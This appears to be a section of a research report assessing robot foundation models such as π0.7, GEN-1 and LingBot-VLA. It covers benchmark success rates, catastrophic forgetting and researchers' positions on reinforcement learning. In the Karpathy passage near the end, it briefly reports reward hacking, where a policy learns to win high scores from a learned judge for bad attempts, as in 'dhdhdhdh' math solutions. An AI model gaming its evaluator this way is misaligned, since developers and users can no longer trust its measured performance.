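A robot can seem to follow instructions when it is only doing what it usually does in that kind of scene. In π0.7's training data, for example, a robot clearing a table puts the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub. The developers therefore asked the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had only recorded food being moved from the fridge to the microwave.

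π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both tasks. On the microwave task, it needed the generated pictures to succeed. The image generator had learned from a great many images on the web, and could draw food going into the fridge even though the robot recordings showed it coming out. These tests are good evidence that the instruction controls what π0.7 does, but the individual movements, such as opening a door or picking up a plate, were familiar.

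Performance still drops when the task is new. *π0.7* reports success rates often above 90 percent for tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 percent for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

### Folding a T-shirt with different arms

One of those combinations was folding a T-shirt with two UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial arms with imprecise grippers. π0.7 had learned folding mostly on a smaller, lighter robot, and its training data included no recordings of a UR5e folding laundry.

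For comparison, the developers recruited ten of their own teleoperators, all in the top 2 percent by experience, with an average of 375 hours on various robots. These operators knew the smaller robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The starting position, time limit and scoring were the same as for the model.

| Who or what controlled the UR5e | Average task progress | Complete success |
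|---|---|---|
| Ten operators, 30 attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with generated goal pictures | 85.6% | 80% |

The two success rates are less precise than they look. If the operators succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 91 percent. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 percent, so the reported figure must come from a different number of attempts or some other calculation.

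The experiment compares π0.7 with people when both are controlling an awkward robot through a task for the first time. The people would have done much better with their own hands, and they would probably have improved after an hour of practice, whereas π0.7's weights stay fixed while it works. The developers told the participants to aim for success, and the paper doesn't compare folding times. The result is evidence of impressive transfer between robots, but it falls well short of showing that the robot folds shirts as well as people do.

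π0.7 also changed its technique. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arms better. It had trained on other tasks with the UR5e, and that is probably where it learned how those arms reach and grasp.

### Appliances, with and without coaching

π0.7 could do some short tasks for which Physical Intelligence had collected no data, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and spinning a desk fan. One of the researchers, Ashwin Balakrishna, said in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that he bought a gear set at random, asked the robot to rotate a gear, and it worked.

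Longer tasks were harder. When the developers simply asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The same was true of emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel.

The developers then used the instructions from these coaching sessions to train the planner that chooses the robot's sub-tasks. Afterwards, the robot did roughly as well by itself on five new tasks as it had with a live coach. Teaching a robot the order of steps this way takes little effort, since nobody has to demonstrate the movements. But the robot isn't learning from reward, and coaching only helps with steps it can already perform when asked.

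The wording of the instructions also matters a lot. BusinessGhana quotes Lucy Shi, another of the company's researchers, as saying that an early air-fryer experiment had a 5 percent success rate, which rose to 95 percent after about half an hour spent refining how they explained the task to the model. The model didn't change in that time, so the improvement came from a person learning what it responds to. Any measure of how much help the robot needed should include that half hour.

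### How new was the air fryer?

Physical Intelligence searched its training data to find out how π0.7 could have learned to use an air fryer. According to its web post on *π0.7*, it found two of its own recordings of a robot closing one, as well as data from DROID, an open collection of robot recordings. The label on one of the company's recordings describes pushing in the basket, but the other describes putting the basket on the counter, which doesn't sound like closing an air fryer. BusinessGhana reports only two relevant recordings in total, one of them from DROID.

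The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* objected that the DROID recording is very close to the test. In the company's own video, a Franka robot arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. The test gives one point for each of four steps, and every one of them has a counterpart in the training data:

| Step | Closest known training data |
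|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | The DROID arm opens one |
| Pick up the sweet potato | Robots pick up many other objects |
| Put it inside | The DROID arm puts a bottle inside |
| Close the air fryer | One of the company's robots pushes in the basket |

The developers had said before The Decoder's article that these recordings look quite different from what their robot did, and that recombining familiar parts is what they mean by compositional generalization.

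The DROID recording makes it hard to call the task unseen. But a handful of recordings from other robots would not normally be enough to teach a policy a task by imitation. Even the short tasks in *EXPO-FT* needed 10 to 40 demonstrations on the robot that would perform them. So π0.7 must have combined the recordings from other robots with skills from elsewhere in its training. This supports the developers' claim about recombination, but it is weak evidence that the robot could operate an appliance whose parts move in an unfamiliar way.

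Searching the training data after the test can't establish how new the task was, because relevant moments may be labeled as something else or occur in the middle of another task. A better test would be to train two copies of the model, one with all air-fryer recordings removed and the other with the same number of random recordings removed, and give both the same coaching. If they did equally well, the air-fryer recordings could not have mattered much.

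In a broader version of this experiment, the developers removed the 20 percent of their data with the most varied tasks. This made π0.7 much worse at new short tasks than removing a random 20 percent did. Task variety helps, but the result doesn't show which recordings contributed to a particular success.

Deleting robot recordings would also not remove what the vision-language backbone and the image generator had learned about air fryers from the web. Researchers could avoid this by building an appliance that doesn't exist anywhere else, such as a box that opens only when the robot twists a ring and slides a panel. They would have to write the instructions before watching the robot try, and count every attempt.

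### Combining the specialists

To get the skills of RECAP's single-task specialists into one model, Physical Intelligence added recordings of the specialists performing their tasks to π0.7's training data, with the usual labels for speed and quality. π0.7 then learned to imitate the specialists, a form of distillation.

According to Physical Intelligence's own tests, π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It completed more attempts per hour than they did at building boxes and folding the hardest laundry item. It isn't clear why π0.7, which learned by imitation, was faster. It may be because it also learned from many other recordings, or because the developers prompted it to work at close to the fastest speeds in its training data.

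To find out what made this possible, they trained one version of π0.7 without the labels and another without the recordings of robots acting on their own during evaluations. Both did worse than the full model on all of these tasks, especially in completions per hour. The recordings left out of the second version came from ordinary policies as well as the RL-trained specialists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the specialists' contribution.

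These results show that one set of weights can hold several skills that RL has improved. But π0.7 didn't practise the tasks itself. To add another skill this way, the developers would have to train a new specialist and then retrain the general model.

The developers suggest autonomous RL on unfamiliar tasks as future work. Training could reasonably start from a success rate of 60 to 80 percent, since the robots in *EXPO-FT* started no higher than that.

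### Whether practice on one task damages others

π0.7 was trained on all its data at once, which protects old skills because the old recordings stay in the training set. A robot that learns new tasks on the job may not have those recordings. As its weights change to suit the latest task, it can lose earlier abilities, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tested how serious this is for VLAs in simulation. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, the 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used in *SimpleVLA-RL*, on one task after another with GRPO, rewarding only success. The model had no access to earlier tasks while it learned a new one. The tasks came from three of the LIBERO sets.

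| Task set | Success before RL | After RL, one task at a time | After RL on all tasks together | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 56.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 0.3 points |
| Different objects | 55.6% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 1.0 point |
| Long tasks | 83.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% | −2.4 points |

The model forgot almost nothing, and on the long tasks it got slightly better at earlier tasks while training on later ones. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when Hu and colleagues changed the camera position, the lighting or the order of the tasks. The model retained its earlier skills well in a longer run with 30 tasks.

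The system improved less on tasks it had not practised. In the set with different objects, its success rate rose from 19.6 to 25.4 percent on tasks left out of training, and to 93.2 percent on practised tasks. Keeping old skills is evidently easier than transferring them to new tasks.

Hu and colleagues didn't update all of the model's weights. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps each original table of weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction to it:

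W = W₀ + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow table of numbers and A is a short, wide one. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so training adjusts only about 262,000 numbers, about 1.6 percent of the number in W₀.

To see what prevented forgetting, they removed one ingredient at a time and repeated the experiment on the spatial tasks:

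| Version | Final success on practised tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks | Success on tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with LoRA on the large model | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of RL | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
| RL on all weights, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0% |
| RL on a small model (12 million parameters) | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 0% |

The small model's loss looks modest probably because it had learned so little that it could forget.

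Imitation reduced performance on earlier tasks the most. It makes every demonstrated action more likely, even one that the policy would choose only once in a thousand times. RL learns from the policy's own attempts, so it rarely encounters such actions and changes the policy more gradually. Li and colleagues saw a similar contrast between imitation and RL.

Model size matters because a large network has many ways to change without affecting what it already knows. Hu and colleagues measured this by comparing the weights that a new task would change with those that earlier training relied on:

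E = Σ f_d g_d² / Σ g_d²

For each weight d, g_d is how strongly the new task would change it, and f_d is how much the old tasks depend on it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new task changed only weights that the old tasks didn't need, E would be 0. E was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also finds that large pretrained robot models forget less than expected.

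LoRA's corrections did not need to be low-rank to preserve performance on earlier tasks. At rank 512, they were on average about as complex as the changes from training all the weights, but performance on earlier tasks fell by only 0.6 points. The changes from training all the weights were about ten times as large in total and much less evenly spread across the network's layers.

RL changes a policy gradually, which helps preserve old skills but also prevents RL from teaching a task at which the policy never succeeds. Starting a new skill with demonstrations, as developers usually do on real robots, brings back some of the risk of forgetting. RECAP may face this risk too, because it also imitates recorded actions, but its developers avoided the question by starting each specialist from the pretrained model.

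Other researchers have found more forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images but don't control robots, on a series of tasks. The models lost earlier abilities under RL as well as under supervised fine-tuning. Penalizing a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, a common safeguard, didn't prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn. Developers measure that drift on the new task, so it indicates how much the model will forget only if the old tasks are similar to the new one. The tasks within each LIBERO set are quite similar, which may partly explain why Hu and colleagues found so little forgetting.

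But the choice of LIBERO can't be the whole explanation, because *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports forgetting on the same benchmark. It attributes the forgetting to a gradual drift in how the model connects images, instructions and movements.

Evidence from real robots is less reassuring than Hu and colleagues' simulations. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing evaluations make VLAs look more resistant to forgetting than they are. It reports that experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for each new one, worked across a range of manipulation tasks. Replay gave no advantage in Hu and colleagues' simulations, where success on the spatial tasks was 80.2 percent with replay and 81.2 percent without it. A direct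 test would train the same VLA by RL on a series of dissimilar tasks on a real robot, with and without replay.

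## Measured performance on manipulation tasks

Published success rates for robot foundation models range from less than 5 percent to 99 percent or more. They depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose and how much they trained the model for each. In *EXPO-FT*, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed all 240 test attempts at eight short tasks after practising each one. On a set of 100 more varied tasks, where it had learned only from demonstrations, it completed 13 percent of attempts.

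### GEN-1 and the 99 percent figure

The highest success rate reported by a robot company is an average of 99 percent for GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026 and described as the first general-purpose model to master simple physical tasks. In its announcement, *GEN-1*, the company compares this with 64 percent for the model's predecessor, GEN-0, and 19 percent for a version without pretraining. The company also filmed long runs in which nobody had to intervene.

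| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Run without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% | More than 200 |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% | More than 200 |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% | More than 100 |
| Packing blocks | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than 1,800 |
| Folding a T-shirt | Not given | Not given | Not given | 86 |
| Sorting car parts into kits | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than an hour |

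The first three rows average 19, 64 and 99 percent, matching the announcement, so its averages seem to be based on those three tasks. Generalist ran the tests itself and doesn't give the number of attempts or a time limit. It acknowledges that some other tasks it tried, which it doesn't name, fell short of 99 percent, and that some jobs would need even higher reliability or speed.

Each result required about an hour of robot data. At GEN-0's pace of 34 seconds per box, an hour is enough for a little over 100 boxes. That is much closer to the practice a person might need than the 1,920 attempts used for π∗0.6's box folding. However, Generalist lists both RL and human guidance among its methods and doesn't say how much of the hour was demonstrations and how much was practice.

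GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. The time runs from when the robot first touches the box to fold it until the folding is complete, so it excludes fetching the cardboard and putting the box away. Generalist reports that the model can work faster than its demonstrations, but doesn't compare it with a person folding the same box by hand.

### What 99 percent means in daily use

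A success rate from a limited number of attempts is only an estimate. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n attempts, a common 95 percent interval for its true success rate, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 99 successes in 100 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 94.6 to 99.8 percent. For a robot that does 500 tasks a day, that range corresponds to between 27 failures a day and about one. At exactly 99 percent, the robot would average five failures a day and have a day without failures only about once in 150 days (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent). Five failures a day might be acceptable if they mean refolding T-shirts, but not if they mean broken phones.

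Generalist's vacuum, box and phone runs add up to about 500 tasks. If GEN-1's true success rate on each were 99 percent, the chance of three runs without a failure would be below 1 percent. The model may be more reliable than 99 percent at these tasks, or Generalist may have shown its best runs. Some items may also have come out badly without anyone stepping in, since the company counts interventions, not failures.

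The run of 1,800 blocks is stronger evidence of reliability. When a robot has no failures in n attempts, the upper 95 percent limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.17 percent. That calculation also assumes that Generalist didn't pick the run from many others. Elite Robots (2026) gives the same run lengths for blocks and boxes in a press release, but it isn't an independent check because the company provided robot arms for the project.

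Reliability drops when the model gets less data for a task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) tested a newer model on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59 percent of the time on average when given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its input, with no change to its weights. It succeeded 83 percent of the time after ten weight updates on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations.

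People can also learn some tasks from five minutes of instruction, but most adults can open a jar nearly every time without any. The ten updates changed the model's weights by less than 0.15 percent, and Generalist compares this kind of training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If that comparison is right, the training was closer to bringing out an existing skill than to teaching a new one.

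### "Human-level" manipulation on video

In May 2026, Genesis AI introduced its model as the first to give robots human-level physical manipulation, in the press release *GENE 26.5* (2026). The company's technical post, *GENE-26.5* (2026), more cautiously describes the model as advancing manipulation to "near-human level".

The evidence consists mainly of normal-speed videos of impressive tasks. In a four-minute cooking task with more than 20 steps, the robot, which has hands with fingers, cracks an egg with one hand and later turns a tomato with one hand while cutting it with the other. In a laboratory task, it uses a pipette and screws on a cap one centimetre wide. In another video, it picks up four objects of different sizes with one hand.

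One set of weights does all of these tasks except playing the piano, for which Genesis AI trained a separate policy by RL in simulation. The robot also solves a Rubik's cube, using moves that an external program works out and passes to the model as instructions, so the video is evidence that the robot can turn the cube accurately but not that it can work out the solution. Most of the difficult skills took less than an hour of robot data each.

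Genesis AI doesn't give success rates with these videos or compare the robot with a person doing the same tasks. A video proves only that the robot succeeded at least once. A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A high pass@k for a language model can mislead in the same way.

The company ran much larger tests in its own simulator, with 200 test scenes for each point on one of its graphs. It used them to show that more pretraining data improves performance on tasks the model has had no specific training for. The tests don't establish how close the robot is to human level.

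### Tasks set by an outsider

Developers can choose tasks that suit their robots, so results on tasks chosen by someone else are more informative. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of everyday tasks in five categories, each with bronze, silver and gold levels. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he demonstrated the tasks himself and thought that home robots were 15 years away. In IEEE Spectrum, he predicted that a robot would earn the bronze medal for doors by December.

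On 22 December 2025, Physical Intelligence claimed that its robot had earned Robot Olympics gold medals for going through a self-closing door with a lever handle, using a key and washing a greasy pan. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 separately for each task, usually on less than nine hours of data. The company didn't use reinforcement learning to make the robot more reliable.

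The average success rate was 52 percent, and the robot completed 72 percent of each task on average. A medal therefore means that the robot can do the task, but not that it does so reliably. The company doesn't report the success rate for each task or the number of attempts.

In the other two categories, Physical Intelligence claimed only silver. Its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, so the robot turned a sock inside out instead, which it learned from about eight hours of data. It could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules didn't allow. The task with the key also differed slightly from Holson's, because the robot picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person's hand.

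Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining. The model succeeded at none of the tasks and, on average, completed 9 percent of a task. Pretraining on robot data evidently helped π0.6 a great deal. Even so, eight hours of demonstrations is far more than a child would need to learn to turn a sock inside out.

Other developers have since tried the same events. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that Xingdong Era beat Physical Intelligence on three of them in April. Its robot was reportedly 35 percent faster than Physical Intelligence's at peeling an orange without a tool, 25 percent faster with the key, and 30 percent faster with the sock. These figures seem to come from Xingdong Era itself, and they compare robots with each other, not with people.

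### One hundred tasks, four models

Wu and colleagues at Robbyant, who developed LingBot-VLA, ran the most extensive comparison on real robots in this report. They fine-tuned LingBot-VLA and three other models on the same 130 demonstrations per task, for 100 tasks from a public list called GM-100. They then gave each model 15 attempts at each task on each kind of robot. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished every step within three minutes. Attempts ended early after a collision or three failed steps in a row. The researchers scored partial progress separately.

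| Model | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 16.9% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| GR00T N1.6, from NVIDIA | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| WALL-OSS | 3.9% | 10.7% |

These are averages over four kinds of two-armed robot. The paper mentions three in some places, and its total of 22,500 attempts fits only three, so the developers probably added the fourth later.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On one of the robots, LingBot-VLA succeeded in all 15 attempts at one task but never succeeded at roughly half of the others. Results also varied between robots. GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14 percent of attempts on the Galaxea R1Pro, compared with 3 to 6 percent on the other three. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the large amount of data from the R1Pro in the model's pretraining.

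Robbyant ran the tests, and its own model ranked first. The low scores are more believable than the ranking, because a developer has little reason to make its own model look bad. They measure how these models perform on a wide range of tasks after a moderate amount of imitation learning, without the RL or extra tuning that could make them more reliable. A company that reports 99 percent success may have a better model, but it also chose the tasks and worked on each until the robot did it well.

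### Blind comparisons between laboratories

In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues tried to take the choice of tasks away from developers. Evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and scenes and ran two policies without knowing which was which. The first study compared seven policies in more than 600 pairs of attempts on real robots. The project has continued, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 10,783 attempts in 3,883 sessions by 17 July 2026.

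RoboArena ranks policies by how often they beat each other. NVIDIA refers to its ratings as Elo scores, the system used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance that policy A beats policy B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A policy with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time. The formula doesn't reveal how often either policy completes the task, and the highest-rated policy could still fail most of the time if the others failed more often.

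Blind testing has not prevented every problem. In June 2026, Pertsch reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. That could bias the ranking if they dropped comparisons that were going badly for their own policy. The leaderboard now marks policies with few evaluations, including one from the Chinese company Spirit that was competing for first place.

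The tasks are also fairly simple. *It Can Think* describes them as mostly picking things up and putting them down with a single arm. It finds no clear winner across RoboArena and two simulated leaderboards, and that π0.5, released in April 2025, still performs well against newer models.

NVIDIA's RoboLab, a simulated leaderboard, does publish success rates, and NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking closely follows RoboArena's. Older models do poorly on RoboLab. For example, Physical Intelligence's π0-FAST completed 98 of 420 attempts in one group of tasks and 14 of 220 in another.

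### Long household chores

The BEHAVIOR challenge tests policies on long household tasks in simulation and ranks them by a "Q-score", which gives credit for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. If the task were to put three cups in a cupboard and close the door, a robot that put all three cups away but left the door open would score 0.75, and the attempt would not count as a full success.

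BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives provisional results for the 2025 competition. The winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4 percent of the tasks in the held-out test, with a Q-score of 0.26. NVIDIA's team came second with 11.4 percent and 0.25. All the success rates are multiples of 0.2 percent, which is consistent with 500 attempts. If there were 500, the winner completed 62 and NVIDIA 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the 18 teams had no full successes.

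The entries date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. The low success rates are unsurprising, because a robot succeeds only if it completes every stage of a long chore.

### Why high simulator scores can mislead

LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks that Li and colleagues used, gives a very different impression. Their policy averaged 99.1 percent on it after RL. But the standard test uses the same tasks, objects and camera position as the training demonstrations, with only small changes in where things start. If the bowl is always near the left edge of the table, a policy can do well by learning to reach there. It may also ignore the instruction if the scene alone shows which task to do.

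Researchers can test whether a policy relies on such shortcuts by moving the camera or the bowl, or rewording the instruction, without retraining the policy. LIBERO-Plus is a version of the test with such changes. The benchmark-tracking site Wizwand lists a best score of 66.3 on the LIBERO-Plus camera test among models that weren't trained on the changed scenes. That is well below 99.1 percent, but the two scores come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure how moving the camera affects a policy.

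Wu and colleagues provide a direct comparison in another simulator, RoboTwin 2.0. They tested the same policies in clean scenes and in scenes with random changes to the background, clutter, table height and lighting:

| Model | Clean scenes | Randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% |

These drops are small, but the policies had been trained on this kind of variation. Their training data included 25,000 demonstrations from randomized scenes and only 2,500 from clean ones. Changes that training doesn't cover can reduce performance much more. In the *TwinRL* experiments on a real robot, for example, a small VLA that had learned to insert a block in one part of the table never succeeded in another part.

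LingBot-VLA's simulator scores are also about five times its 16.9 percent score on 100 real-robot tasks. Simulation alone doesn't explain the gap, because the tasks were different and the model had 550 demonstrations per task in the simulator, compared with 130 on each real robot. But anyone who saw only the simulator scores would badly overestimate how well the model performs on the real tasks.

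### Robots at work

Customers' records can show how a robot performs with objects that nobody has arranged for a test. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its π0.6 model. Weave Robotics uses it to fold laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra uses it to pack online orders in warehouses. Staff at both companies step in remotely when a robot has trouble.

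Ultra reports that its robot worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92 percent for the laundromat and attributes the figure to Physical Intelligence's co-founder Sergey Levine. Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, people controlled its robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

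The share of time a robot works without help doesn't show how often it needs help. RoboHorizon also reports that the warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, or 1,320 in eight hours. If people took 20 seconds to fix each problem, the 17 minutes they spent helping would cover about 52 interventions, or one for every 25 items. If they took two minutes, there would have been about nine, or one for every 150 items. An employer would want to know how often people had to intervene, because frequent interruptions make it harder for one person to supervise several robots.

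A general model can do useful work in these workplaces, but it works better after training on data from the business that uses it. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining, interventions per load of laundry fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42 percent. Adding Ultra's data increased the number of items packed per hour.

Neither company reports how fast its workers do the same job. A rate of 165 items an hour is one every 22 seconds, which might be fast for awkward parcels and slow for small, uniform ones. More such records may appear soon, because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a beta service that lets other companies fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots.

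### Results by type of task

The table gives the best result for each type of task in the studies and announcements covered so far. Both human figures come from people teleoperating robot arms, not using their own hands.

| Type of task | Best result | Who measured it | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short tasks, after RL on each | 30 out of 30 on every task | Dong and colleagues | None |
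| Folding boxes, packing phones and servicing vacuums | 99% success | Generalist | None |
| Inserting an Ethernet cable | Median of 1.3 seconds | Physical Intelligence | 2.9 seconds by teleoperation |
| Making espresso | Above 90% success | Physical Intelligence | None |
| Folding a T-shirt with an unfamiliar robot | 80% success | Physical Intelligence | 80.6% by teleoperation |
| Short tasks after one demonstration | 59% success | Generalist | None |
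| Everyday tasks set by an outsider | 52% success | Physical Intelligence | None |
| Cooking and laboratory work with robot hands | Video only | Genesis AI | None |
| 100 varied tasks on real robots | 16.9% success | Wu and colleagues | None |
| Long household chores in simulation | 12.4% success | BEHAVIOR | None |
| Packing orders in a warehouse | 96.4% autonomy over one shift | Ultra | None |
| Folding laundry in a laundromat | 92% autonomy | Physical Intelligence and Weave | None |

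## Experiments that would confirm or refute human-level learning

None of the robot studies so far has had people and a robot learn the same unfamiliar task and recorded how much each practiced. Researchers who disagree about RL therefore have little shared evidence, but their positions imply different results for such an experiment.

### What each position predicts

David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, are the most optimistic about learning by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent but probably not superhuman at many important tasks. They expect agents to go further by learning mostly from their own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and then generated 100 million more by RL.

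"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rewards should come from the environment, such as a student's exam results, instead of from an expert's opinion of the lesson. If an expert judges each action in advance, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. So a robot rewarded for results should eventually outperform one that learned from demonstrations, and should keep improving with more experience. The paper also argues that today's technology is already powerful enough for this kind of learning, given the right algorithms.

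Silver and Sutton have since founded separate companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building a system that its investors Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as learning everything from basic motor skills upwards, with no pretraining or imitation. This is a bolder claim than the one examined here, which starts from a broadly trained system. There is no public evidence for it yet. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) reports a $1.1 billion funding round and several prominent hires, but no results.

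Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed co-founded Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, also thinks continuous learning is one of the last missing pieces. On this view, a robot whose weights keep changing while it works should overtake one with fixed weights, without losing its old skills. Sutton distrusts simulators, whereas Vedder expects robots to do most of their practice in simulation.

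Physical Intelligence fine-tuned general pretrained models through practice for RECAP and RL Token, and *π0.7* suggests autonomous RL on unfamiliar tasks as a next step. This approach makes sense only if a pretrained model needs much less practice than an untrained one, but it doesn't require the robot to learn as quickly as a person.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, doubts that RL in its present form is a good way to learn. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that learning from a final reward is like "sucking supervision through a straw". RL uses that one reward to make every step of a long attempt more or less likely, whereas a person would review which parts went well.

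Information theory can put a number on this. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and about 0.08 bits when p is 1 percent. The verdicts on the box-folding robot's 1,920 attempts therefore contained at most 1,920 bits, or 240 bytes, which is about as much as two sentences of plain text. The robot also learned from operators' corrections, from how long each attempt took and from a value function that used the camera images, so it had far more than 240 bytes to work with. Karpathy's criticism applies better to the simplest form of GRPO, which uses nothing except the verdict.

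Karpathy predicts that people won't need the hundreds of attempts that RL needs, except perhaps for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop, which he thinks people may learn by something like RL. If he is right, robots should compare better with people on a pool shot than on working out how an unfamiliar lock opens. He also expects any neural network that judges attempts to be reliable for perhaps 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000, because the policy will learn to get high scores for bad attempts. In one case he describes, a language model used as the judge gave full marks to mathematics solutions that ended in "dhdhdhdh".

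Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has ruled out that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports a milder view from a conference in June 2026, where he called building better language models "kind of a slow way". His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models that predict the consequences of possible actions and choose among them.

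LeCun argued most recently, in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car drives itself under all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The driving example is a little unfair, because a teenager already has years of experience with roads and moving objects, and a few hours of practice don't make anyone a safe driver under all conditions. But researchers can still test the prediction it implies, that systems built on language models should need far more practice than people on physical tasks, and that world models should narrow the gap.

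Researchers could test all of these predictions by training different versions of a system on the same tasks:

| Position | Versions to compare | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | With and without pretraining | The version without pretraining eventually does as well or better |
| Sutton | Changing and fixed weights during use | The version with changing weights pulls ahead and keeps its old skills |
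| Physical Intelligence | With and without pretraining | The pretrained version needs much less practice |
| Karpathy | A final verdict only, and a detailed review of each attempt | The version with reviews needs far fewer attempts |
| LeCun | A language-model backbone, and planning with a world model | The world model needs much less practice on physical tasks |

Silver and Physical Intelligence could both be right, because pretraining might give a system a head start and still limit what it finally achieves. The experiment would therefore have to continue well after the pretrained version becomes competent.

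### A test with real robots

A decisive experiment on the main claim could work as follows:

1. The developers give an independent laboratory a frozen copy of the model and its learning procedure. They can't change the settings for individual tasks.
2. Outsiders then choose 20 tasks, such as tying a box shut with string or opening a container with an unfamiliar catch.
3. The laboratory lets the robot attempt each task 60 times and keeps only tasks at which it never succeeds. Its true success rate on these is then probably below 5 percent.
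4. Skilled teleoperators try each task with the same robot, to make sure that its arms and grippers are capable of it.
5. People who have never done the task learn it, some with their bare hands and some by teleoperation. They and the AI system get the same written instructions and one video of somebody doing the task.
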